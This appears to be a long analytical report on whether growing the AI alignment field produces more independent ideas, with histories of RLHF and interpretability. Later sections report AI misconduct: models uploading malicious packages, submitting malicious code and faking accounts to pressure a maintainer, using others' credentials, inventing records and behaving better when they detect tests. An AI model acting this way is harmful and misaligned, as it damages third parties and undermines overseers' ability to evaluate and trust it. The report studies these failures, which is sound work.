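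The approach works only if each round of improvement keeps up with the next model's abilities. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. The Claude break-ins of 2026 happened despite earlier gains on audits. Faster progress in 2027 and 2028 would leave less time to study each model before its successor arrived.

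Leike also expects many current methods to stop working once people can no longer understand what a model is doing. His team spent much of 2025 on the related problem of supervising hard tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress. On Soares's view, this could mean that an important concept is missing. Leike's best guess is instead that the tasks for which his team has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have nothing to improve. If he is right, many people could help at once by creating better tasks.

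## Whether a larger field tries more ideas or fewer

Making several attempts at once protects alignment research from a bad choice of direction only if the attempts differ. More researchers might come up with more ideas, or with fewer if newcomers copy established researchers and funders prefer familiar ideas. Studies of other sciences suggest that growth can make it harder for new ideas to catch on, although some of these studies rely on a disputed measure of novelty. Since 2022, the number of alignment organisations has grown much faster than the number of research directions.

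### An argument about 150 people

In September 2022 Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace posted an argument against despair, which Ace wrote up from Woods's ideas. The AI safety researchers Woods had met at a retreat thought most or all of the work in the field was useless. Woods thought it was defensible to believe disaster was likely, but not to be certain of it. Researchers are bad at judging how close they are to a solution. For example, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away.

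Woods also thought slow progress was to be expected, because about 150 people worked full time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier, and most important discoveries had taken thousands of scientists. Woods wanted tens of thousands of people to work on alignment for several decades, and thought one of the newcomers might be a year away from the crucial insight.

The main critic in the comments did not think progress depended much on the number of researchers. The critic argued that a company gives a hard technical problem to its best people instead of to 10,000 people, and thought that 20 people often achieve far more than thousands. The critic also said that newcomers were taking up the time of the researchers most likely to make headway, a problem that the shortage of mentors makes worse. Leading researchers often told the critic that their working environment had got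 worse as more people with less background joined.

Alignment also has no clear measure of success, such as the money a startup makes, so a large field would probably optimise something that only resembled progress. The critic's example was cognitive psychology, where researchers pursued statistically significant results and, in the critic's view, produced less insight than the psychologist Daniel Kahneman did alone.

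Finally, the critic expected large groups to conform. In 2020, far more countries and researchers than ever before could have tried unusual responses to a pandemic, but most governments adopted similar policies at about the same time. Another commenter pointed out that Sweden was an exception.

Woods agreed that 10,000 people in one organisation would be unwieldy, but said they could work alone or in hundreds of organisations, and deal with no more colleagues than researchers already did. Woods thought it would be very surprising if 150 were the ideal number, but conceded that the field could not yet make good use of 10,000 people. The critic replied that most newcomers need guidance and want to belong to a community, so they have to coordinate even if they work for different employers. The critic had seen startup scenes in Germany where everybody chased the same measures of success.

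The critic also thought that promising new research agendas had become much rarer over the previous five years, while the community around the field grew. A commenter answered that new groups and agendas were appearing everywhere. The critic agreed about the groups, but said that nearly all the agendas the commenter listed were at least five years old.

Woods suggested several reasons for this. Joining an existing agenda is easier than inventing one, and newcomers who are told to be humble and find a mentor tend to defer to authority. The critic's acquaintances might also have become so pessimistic that every new idea looked bad to them. Only the last reason casts doubt on whether new ideas had become rarer. The others explain how a field can grow without getting new ideas, as the critic argued, but a field could try to address these causes without turning people away.

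### Counting approaches instead of people

Suppose that alignment researchers are pursuing n approaches, each with the same chance p of working, and that success or failure in one tells us nothing about the others. Then

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, an invented figure, the results are:

| Independent approaches | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
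| 40 | 33% |
| 300 | 95% |

Suppose each approach has an independent 1% chance of success, however many people work on it. If 300 people each try a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. If they share ten approaches, the chance is about 10%. Doubling the field to 600 doesn't raise that chance if the newcomers join the same ten. If growth leads people to abandon five of the ten, the chance falls by about half.

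Adding people to a team usually improves its chance of success. But if each person working alone has a 1% chance, ten teams of 30 would each need a 26% chance to match 300 separate attempts, which is unlikely if team members duplicate much of one another's work. Some approaches, however, are hopeless for one person. If an approach needs ten people to have any chance, 300 people working alone will achieve nothing, and they would do better in 30 teams of ten.

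The approaches also need to be independent, and many projects can share one weakness. For example, several companies and research groups are interested in monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Suppose 300 groups each develop their own version of this, and there is an even chance that future models will stop reasoning in readable text, which would make every version fail. If the text stays readable, each version has a 2% chance of working. Each still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 50%, compared with 95% if their chances were independent.

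Newcomers' ideas overlap too. One researcher guessed that about 75% of people who come to alignment from machine learning start with some version of the same idea, training an AI to help with the problem, perhaps by interpreting another AI or finding flaws in its plans. The researcher thought these were reasonable topics to work on, but not yet solutions. If 300 newcomers followed this pattern, and either all the versions worked or none did, they would bring 76 independent approaches, with a 53% chance that at least one works. That is far below the 95% for 300 independent approaches, but well above the 10% for ten. Growth can therefore help even if most newcomers think alike, as long as the rest pursue their own ideas.

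### Getting noticed in a large field

The formula assumes that other researchers will notice when an approach works. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that this becomes less likely as a field publishes more. They analysed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, across 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a year.

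| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% (papers from 1980) | 9 years | – | Under 1 year |
| Share of papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share of papers with a disruption score in the top 5% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

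In large fields, the same papers remain the most cited from year to year. As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, while the share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. These figures are estimates from curves fitted to the data.

Successful papers rise faster in large fields, which means papers there become famous almost at once or not at all. In a small field, a paper can gather readers over several years as people find it in other papers' references.

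Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by comparing it with papers they already know, so authors tie their work to famous papers and avoid ideas that don't fit. New ideas also compete for attention. If too many arrive together, only a few researchers notice each one, and none reaches the whole field.

The study cannot prove that size causes the problem. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans discuss the possibility that young fields explore until they find a productive set of ideas and then grow because those ideas work. Size still had an effect after they accounted for the passage of time, and even veteran researchers cited famous papers more as their fields grew, but Chu and Evans could not rule this explanation out. They also concede that a field can progress while its most-cited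 paper stays the same. Few people would call molecular biology stagnant, yet a 1976 paper has been its most cited every year since 1982.

If the number of safety papers kept growing by about 81% a year, the field would publish more than 10,000 in 2027. In other fields of that size, only about a quarter of papers are mainly disruptive. Alignment papers already compete for readers with the rest of machine learning, which is far larger.

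Chu and Evans counted papers rather than researchers, though, and safety papers have multiplied much faster than safety staff. A growing field could try to avoid this problem by rewarding researchers for writing fewer papers. Chu and Evans recommend that universities value fewer, deeper contributions, and that the most prestigious journals give more space to work that is less tied to the famous papers. Most alignment fellowships do the opposite, since they expect a paper or something similar within a few months.

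Easily tested ideas may still spread in a large field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls the study's argument very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a single researcher or small laboratory can check. Deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR both spread quickly through large fields. If this applies to alignment, a new way of catching models that cheat should still spread as the field grows, because anyone with access to a model can try it, but a new theory of agency would have much more difficulty gaining acceptance.

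### Small teams and outsiders

A large field can be made up of small teams. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams tended to introduce new ideas and large teams to develop existing ones. The sociologist John Walsh points out in The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?* that the difference appears even between teams of one and ten people. He thinks small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers.

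This supports Woods's answer about hundreds of organisations. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans recommends that funders act like venture capitalists and support many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. The independent-approaches formula leads to nearly the same recommendation. Large teams are still useful for turning new ideas into something reliable, and the sociologist Jason Owen-Smith told The Scientist that science needs both small and large teams. People with unusual ideas may prefer small teams, in which case splitting up a large team would not make its members more original.

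Even small, separate teams may all defer to the same few leaders. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died prematurely. Former collaborators published less in those researchers' fields, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. These were established fields with unusually powerful leaders, so the effect could be weaker in a young field.

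One commentator on alignment expects a similar delay. In a new and difficult field, young researchers first add details to the founders' ideas, and may need 20 to 30 years to develop serious criticisms of them. If so, recruiting quickly while the founders still dominate will mostly produce more people adding details.

### The dispute over measuring disruption

Much of this evidence depends on a single index, whose formula AcaWiki's *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* gives as

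D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

For a given paper, nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of the works in its reference list, nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and some of those works, and nₖ is the number that cite only those works. If the three numbers are 50, 30 and 20, D is (50 − 30)/100, or 0.2. D is 1 if all the later papers counted cite the paper without any of its references, and −1 if they all cite it along with at least one of them.

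In January 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive over several decades. Funk described this as a loss of intensity in breakthrough discoveries, according to *Progress and research disruptiveness*. The number of papers had risen enormously over the same period, so the finding seemed to strongly support doubts that more research means more ideas.

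Vincent Holst and colleagues later argued, also in *Nature*, that most of the decline came from faults in the data and disappears after correction, as *Maybe scientific progress isn’t slowing after all* reports. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, nⱼ and nₖ in the formula are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it. If older records are more often incomplete, older science will look more disruptive than it was.

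Missing books cause a similar error. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes work by Leibel and Bornmann, who note that social scientists often cite books that the main databases don't index, which inflates their papers' disruption scores. Social scientists also tend to work in smaller teams than, say, particle physicists, so a comparison across all fields could exaggerate how disruptive small teams are.

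Even a perfectly calculated disruption score would not measure progress. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including to please colleagues, and Funk told the Taipei Times (2023) that citations are noisy data. He also said that people should not confuse disruption with importance, giving the example of LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. In *Is science really running out of disruption?*, Newig and colleagues go further and doubt that the index can show whether work advanced its field.

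Wu and colleagues' main result depends on the disputed index, and so do the last two rows of the table from Chu and Evans, who used disruption scores supplied by Wu. Chu and Evans's other results, the growing share of citations that goes to famous papers and the stability of the list of most-cited papers, don't use it. The evidence that attention concentrates in large fields is therefore stronger than the evidence that large fields have fewer new ideas.

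### New directions in alignment since 2022

The dataset of events in AI safety gives rough dates for when several technical directions began.

| Direction | Began | Early landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2005 | MIRI's predecessor turned to AI risk |
| Learning from human feedback | 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2020 | Papers on circuits in neural networks |
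| AI control | 2021 | Founding of Redwood Research |
| Evaluations for dangerous abilities | 2022 | ARC Evals, now METR |
| Model organisms | 2024 | Anthropic's paper on "sleeper agents" |

At least two of the dataset's 18 directions are therefore new since 2022, or three if AI control counts from 2023, when Redwood set out a formal research agenda. The number of organisations grew much faster. The dataset lists 24 founded in 2024 alone, the most of any year, and many of them had only one to five people. The dataset covers recent years more fully, but even allowing for that, the critic's distinction between new groups and new ideas seems to have held up.

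A count of directions can also miss new ideas, because it depends on how finely someone divides the field. The critic in 2022 treated work on getting models to reveal what they know as another version of scalable oversight, and the dataset puts very different kinds of interpretability under one heading. Some small groups founded since 2022 have unusual aims. Softmax works on aligning many AI agents with one another, and Formation Research studies how bad arrangements could become permanent.

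A new approach adds most to the chance of success when it would not fail for the same reasons as existing ones. AI control, for example, assumes that a model may be misaligned and tries to limit the damage, so it could still work if every attempt to give models good goals failed. One approach like this may help more than a dozen variations on an existing method.

It is harder to credit these additions to the growing number of researchers. Experienced people at established groups started the work on evaluations and model organisms, and both directions needed capable models to study. ARC Evals began inside the Alignment Research Center, and the sleeper agents paper came from Anthropic. Newcomers later helped develop these ideas, but the ideas might well have appeared in a field half the size.

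Some researchers think the field's growth has added little work on the hardest part of the problem. *PSA*, a June 2026 post, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. The exceptions it lists are the Alignment Research Center, probably Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. It classes most other safety work, including evaluations and control, as indirect. If each entry on that list were one independent approach with a 1% chance of success, the field would have about a 4% chance, however many people did indirect work.

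A reply to *PSA* calls this a significant overstatement. It objects to counting the Alignment Research Center's speculative form of interpretability as alignment while leaving out everyone who builds on existing interpretability methods. The objection seems right, since nobody knows which methods will still work on superintelligent systems. But the reply agrees that machine-learning researchers undervalue work on foundations and on methods that could scale indefinitely.

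### Whether outsiders bring different methods

People from other disciplines should be the best source of independent ideas, and some, such as the economists in the UK's Alignment Project, have brought methods that alignment researchers rarely used. These methods clearly differ from what most fellowships teach, but the field gained them because a funder looked for them. It is too early to say whether they work.

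Expertise can also narrow people's thinking. A commenter on *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* thought that people with successful careers elsewhere would avoid several beginners' mistakes but might mistakenly believe that alignment would progress five times faster if everybody understood their old field. The commenter admitted to having done this.

One person who talks to many beginners found that a lot of them did not feel allowed to have their own research direction, for vague social reasons. Repeatedly telling them to go ahead sometimes helped. More established researchers may hold back for fear of losing their place in the field. *What just happened?* says that wanting to stay in existing networks of power and money often makes people less open to alternatives.

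Safety research is moving out of universities, which may add to this pressure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies and nonprofits increasingly do the work, because they have more resources and can move faster. A tenured professor can spend years on an idea that colleagues dislike, but a company researcher may have to switch projects when the company's priorities change. Growth at a few companies could therefore bring in many researchers but few new approaches.

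*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argues that the field should let many incompatible schools of thought develop, as physicists have done with quantum mechanics, because purely theoretical work need not create any extra risk. But theorists have few experiments to show which school is wrong, so a bad one could attract newcomers for years.

The mathematicians who visit Tsimerman's institute could each bring the field a different way of thinking about alignment, or spend the semester learning their hosts' way.

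## What growth achieved in two research directions

Two research directions have already attracted many new researchers. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rose from about 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and papers on interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Both directions are old enough to show what a much larger group added to what a small group already knew. RLHF helped make language models useful to ordinary people, and companies now use interpretability to check models before release. In both directions, the hardest part of the original problem is still unsolved.

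### Learning from people's judgments

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. If a robot has to scramble an egg, any formula based on its sensor readings will probably leave out something the cook cares about, and the robot will learn to satisfy the formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the computer learn the score from people's choices instead. Their method runs three processes at once:

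1. The system acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn the highest predicted score it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. The person can also call them equal or impossible to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer. Its scores become the target in the first process.

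The reward predictor treats people's choices as a matter of probability:

chance that a person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted scores of the two clips. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person chooses clip 1 is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if clip 1 scores one point more, and to 95% if it scores three points more. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as well as possible.

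Researchers had already been training systems on human ratings since at least 2011, but on much simpler tasks. The work closest to the 2017 method used tasks with at most four degrees of freedom and relied on hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, as well as systems that played Atari games. Because the clips were short, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison, so the 700 comparisons for a robot task took an hour at most. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to describe in a formula. Only six people wrote the paper, including Dario Amodei and Shane Legg.

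With a language model, people compare two answers instead of two clips, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, even when the original was more than 100 times larger. The training mainly made the model more useful. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions, whereas InstructGPT usually responded with an answer. InstructGPT also made up facts less often, and companies could use the same method to train models to refuse dangerous requests. ChatGPT came out later that year, and RLHF became a standard part of building commercial models.

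All this happened before more than 95% of the papers in the count were published. Many of the later papers made the method less resource-intensive or more reliable. In 2023, for example, a Stanford team introduced direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward predictor. Small groups can now run experiments that used to need a more complicated system, which is a real gain in tractability. However, direct preference optimization does not improve the human judgments it uses.

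Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour even if they can't demonstrate it. When people can't recognise it either, the second process fails. The 2017 method allows for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but consistent ones don't. Suppose a model writes pairs of programs, one correct but untidy and the other tidy with a hidden security flaw, and reviewers choose the flawed program 60% of the time. By the formula above, the predictor learns to score the flawed program about 0.4 points higher. Collecting a million more comparisons wouldn't correct this, and neither would adding a thousand reviewers unless they were better at finding the flaw.

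Growth has done much less for scalable oversight. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. Leike's team made little progress on a closely related problem in 2025. More researchers might well help if they chose to work on scalable oversight.

More researchers may not make the problem easier, partly because success is hard to measure in some areas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests already have public benchmarks. A newcomer can try a remedy for one of these failures and see whether the score improves, and AI agents have begun to do the same. Results in scalable oversight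 are rarely this easy to check, because the people judging them may make the same mistakes as the people who trained the model.

### Looking inside models

In 2020 a small group around the researcher Chris Olah began publishing studies of how image-recognition networks work internally. By 2021 researchers at Anthropic wanted to do the same for language models, working out their computations as a programmer might recover readable source code from a finished program. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the original reasons, which were that success could explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps predict the problems of powerful models not yet built.

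A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, many of which come from individual artificial neurons. Researchers first hoped to find a neuron for each concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 might represent "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

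Sparse autoencoders became the main tool for separating these combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list of "features", then tries to rebuild the original from those features. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

rebuilding error + c × total strength of the active features

The first term keeps the features accurate. The second keeps most of them at zero, so that any piece of text activates only a few. The constant c sets the balance between the two. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. In 2023 this worked on a tiny model with 512 neurons, where one feature seemed to stand for God. The next year Anthropic applied the method to a commercial Claude model. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began mentioning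 the bridge in unrelated answers.

These results attracted many people. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on this ambitious kind of interpretability. That would be between a sixth and a third of the 604 technical researchers in McAleese's estimate, although the two estimates may cover different groups of people.

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately, but Smith and colleagues admit they didn't know what a better score meant in practice. The team learned more from practical tests, and the results were mostly disappointing. It had expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar text than ordinary detectors, but they generally did not. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. But they were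 good for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model planning ahead or pursuing a hidden goal. The team cut back the work because the technique did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

Other groups had similar trouble. Astral Codex Ten writes that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature for God might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring passage. More people were working on sparse autoencoders, but they had not settled whether the method was useful. Smith and colleagues think they could have made much faster progress by testing it on practical tasks from the start, which would have required better judgment more than a larger team.

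The best-known practical success used a simpler method. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at noticing tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a steering vector to counteract this. They compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction corresponding to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

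Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than a vector from a single pair of prompts. The 8% is also uncertain, because altering a model's activations can have side effects, and Smith and colleagues consider ruling these out a central difficulty. Even so, the test with the vector was far more informative than a score of zero. Smith and colleagues add that the job required little understanding of how the model worked, but that interpretability researchers were the best people for it because they had learned to manipulate a model's internals. The field's growth probably increased the number of people with this skill, even if much of their earlier research led nowhere.

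*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that produces explanations in ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The descriptions therefore have to carry information, but the training doesn't require them to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

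Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. This happened in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts and in less than 1% of real use. An auditor who read only the model's answers and written reasoning would have missed them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on a complete account of how models work, but now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another is that the company increasingly has to explain why its models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. Both teams have become more useful to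 people releasing models now, but the hope of predicting the ways in which much more powerful models will fail remains mostly unfulfilled.

The older ambition may still recover. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped propose the idea of superposition, argued that the field had misread its evidence. One famous neuron appeared to respond to both cats and cars, but when Cammarata spent a few seconds looking for something the pictures had in common, he found a V shape. In a preliminary check of a large language model, Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neuron responses served one main function and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

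Some people at OpenAI saw this as a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers thought it was only fine. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi places it in between and warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with much lower earlier figures. If Cammarata is right, hundreds of papers started from a mistaken explanation, which a veteran corrected by looking again at an old picture.

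Newcomers have helped to find out how useful neurons are. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Without fellowships, the field might have done this useful work later, but like most new results in interpretability, it started from an idea that experienced researchers already had.

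### Has alignment become easier?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Their first reason is that language models pick up a good understanding of human values before anyone tries to align them, because they begin by learning from enormous amounts of human writing. A developer can then ask a model to be helpful and harmless and expect it to know roughly what the words mean. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI would ever understand human values. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had mastered the board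 game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nothing in those games could teach it what people care about.

The second reason, which Leike shares, is that models have improved gradually enough for developers to learn from their mistakes. Dalrymple also found current models better aligned than he had expected and was optimistic about using AI systems to supervise others. None of these arguments depends on the number of alignment researchers. Language models learned about human values as a by-product of learning to predict text, and they improved gradually because companies developed them that way. Researchers still had to use these opportunities, for example by building model organisms to test remedies on.

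In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Greenblatt likewise expects many methods to break down once models are far more capable than people.

Then, in the 2026 cybersecurity tests, models that were not yet far more capable than people engaged in serious misconduct. Anthropic disclosed the four Claude break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly but found no attempt to hide this.

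According to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then backed away from that position. The misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet, but it does not explain why the models carried on despite signs that the systems were real.

A separate case is harder to excuse as confusion. In a test by AISI in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person who was not part of the test did not make attacks less frequent. Asked separately, the model often said attacking would be harmful.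 AISI describes these results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

This weakens the first argument for optimism. The model understood that the attack was wrong, just as o3 had known its user did not want it to cheat. Learning from human writing may have solved the problem of getting AI to understand what people value, but a model also has to act on that understanding when it conflicts with the task. In December 2026 Lindsey's team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

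The second argument has better support. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's scenario, as one would expect if developers learn from their mistakes. But their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

OpenAI has found that tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Its *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. To the company's surprise, these models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing them. In other work, however, OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

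On this evidence, alignment has become easier in one respect, because people can now state what they want in ordinary language and study a system that understands it. It is still hard to make the system do what they want in unfamiliar situations, and to check work that nobody can judge.

### Who or what deserves the credit

Computing power, model capability and commercial demand all grew during the same years as the number of researchers, so the timing alone doesn't show that more researchers caused the improvements in models. Companies would have paid people to improve RLHF even if nobody had been worried about AI, because customers want an assistant that follows instructions.

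Interpretability later became commercially attractive. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November OpenAI also agreed to let Goodfire's researchers work inside the company as outside assessors. Some of the resulting research might have happened even if the alignment field had not grown.

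Better models also made some of the new methods possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a model that could describe activations in words and enough computing power to train two copies of it. No number of researchers could have done this with the models of 2020. Cammarata thinks larger models are easier to understand because their neurons respond to narrower concepts.

Scores from Anthropic's models show that it would be misleading to credit researchers with every improvement. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, discussed in December 2026. On an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, larger models scored lower: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The best score is 16% lower than the worst. All four models come from one company and recent generations,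 so a change in the number of alignment researchers is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Size may not explain all of it either, because Anthropic could have taken more care with its largest models. Kaplan also warned that models' growing awareness of tests complicates the comparison.

Researchers may still have made a difference. Greenblatt thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%. But trying harder in this sense includes slowing down and spending more on computing power, as well as hiring. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also believes safe AI is possible but doubts companies will build it without regulation.

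Comparing similar projects that differ mainly in funding would give better evidence. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. Following the other 41 for a few years could show how much of the work would have happened anyway, although the comparison would be imperfect because the reviewers presumably chose the stronger proposals. If work on scalable oversight had slowed after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, while models and computing power kept improving, that would also suggest the people mattered. But the work continued elsewhere, so the number of people doing it may hardly have changed.

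## What changes when AI systems do the research

A field needs years to recruit, train and supervise a thousand more human researchers, but someone can start a thousand copies of a trained AI model and switch them off when the work is finished. In an Anthropic experiment described below, an AI agent doing alignment research cost about $4 an hour to run, while human researchers earned $150 an hour.

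If AI agents could do everything a researcher does, the size of the field would depend mainly on how much computing power it could afford, and its shortage of mentors and senior staff would matter much less. But agents need computing power to run experiments as well as to reason, and somebody has to check whether their results are right.

### What agents do inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points out that part of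 the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

If an AI system succeeds at 46% of tasks, the time it saves researchers depends on how long they take to tell good work from bad. Suppose they give it 100 tasks that would take them three hours each, check every result and redo the failures themselves. Doing all 100 tasks without the system would take 300 hours.

| Agents' success rate | Total time if each check takes 15 minutes | Total time if each check takes an hour |
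|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 256 hours | 331 hours |
| 46% (October) | 187 hours | 262 hours |

If each task had taken an hour to check, checking the March agents' work would have taken more time than the agents saved. The checking times are invented, but work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

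OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth the effort. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In separate questions, the company asked researchers how much of their team's computing power and how much of its headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of headcount. This suggests that agents can already replace some human help, though researchers may be more willing to give up colleagues in a hypothetical question than in practice.

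People still supply most of the ideas. The researchers responsible for pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said a person had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring credited all the ideas they named to people.

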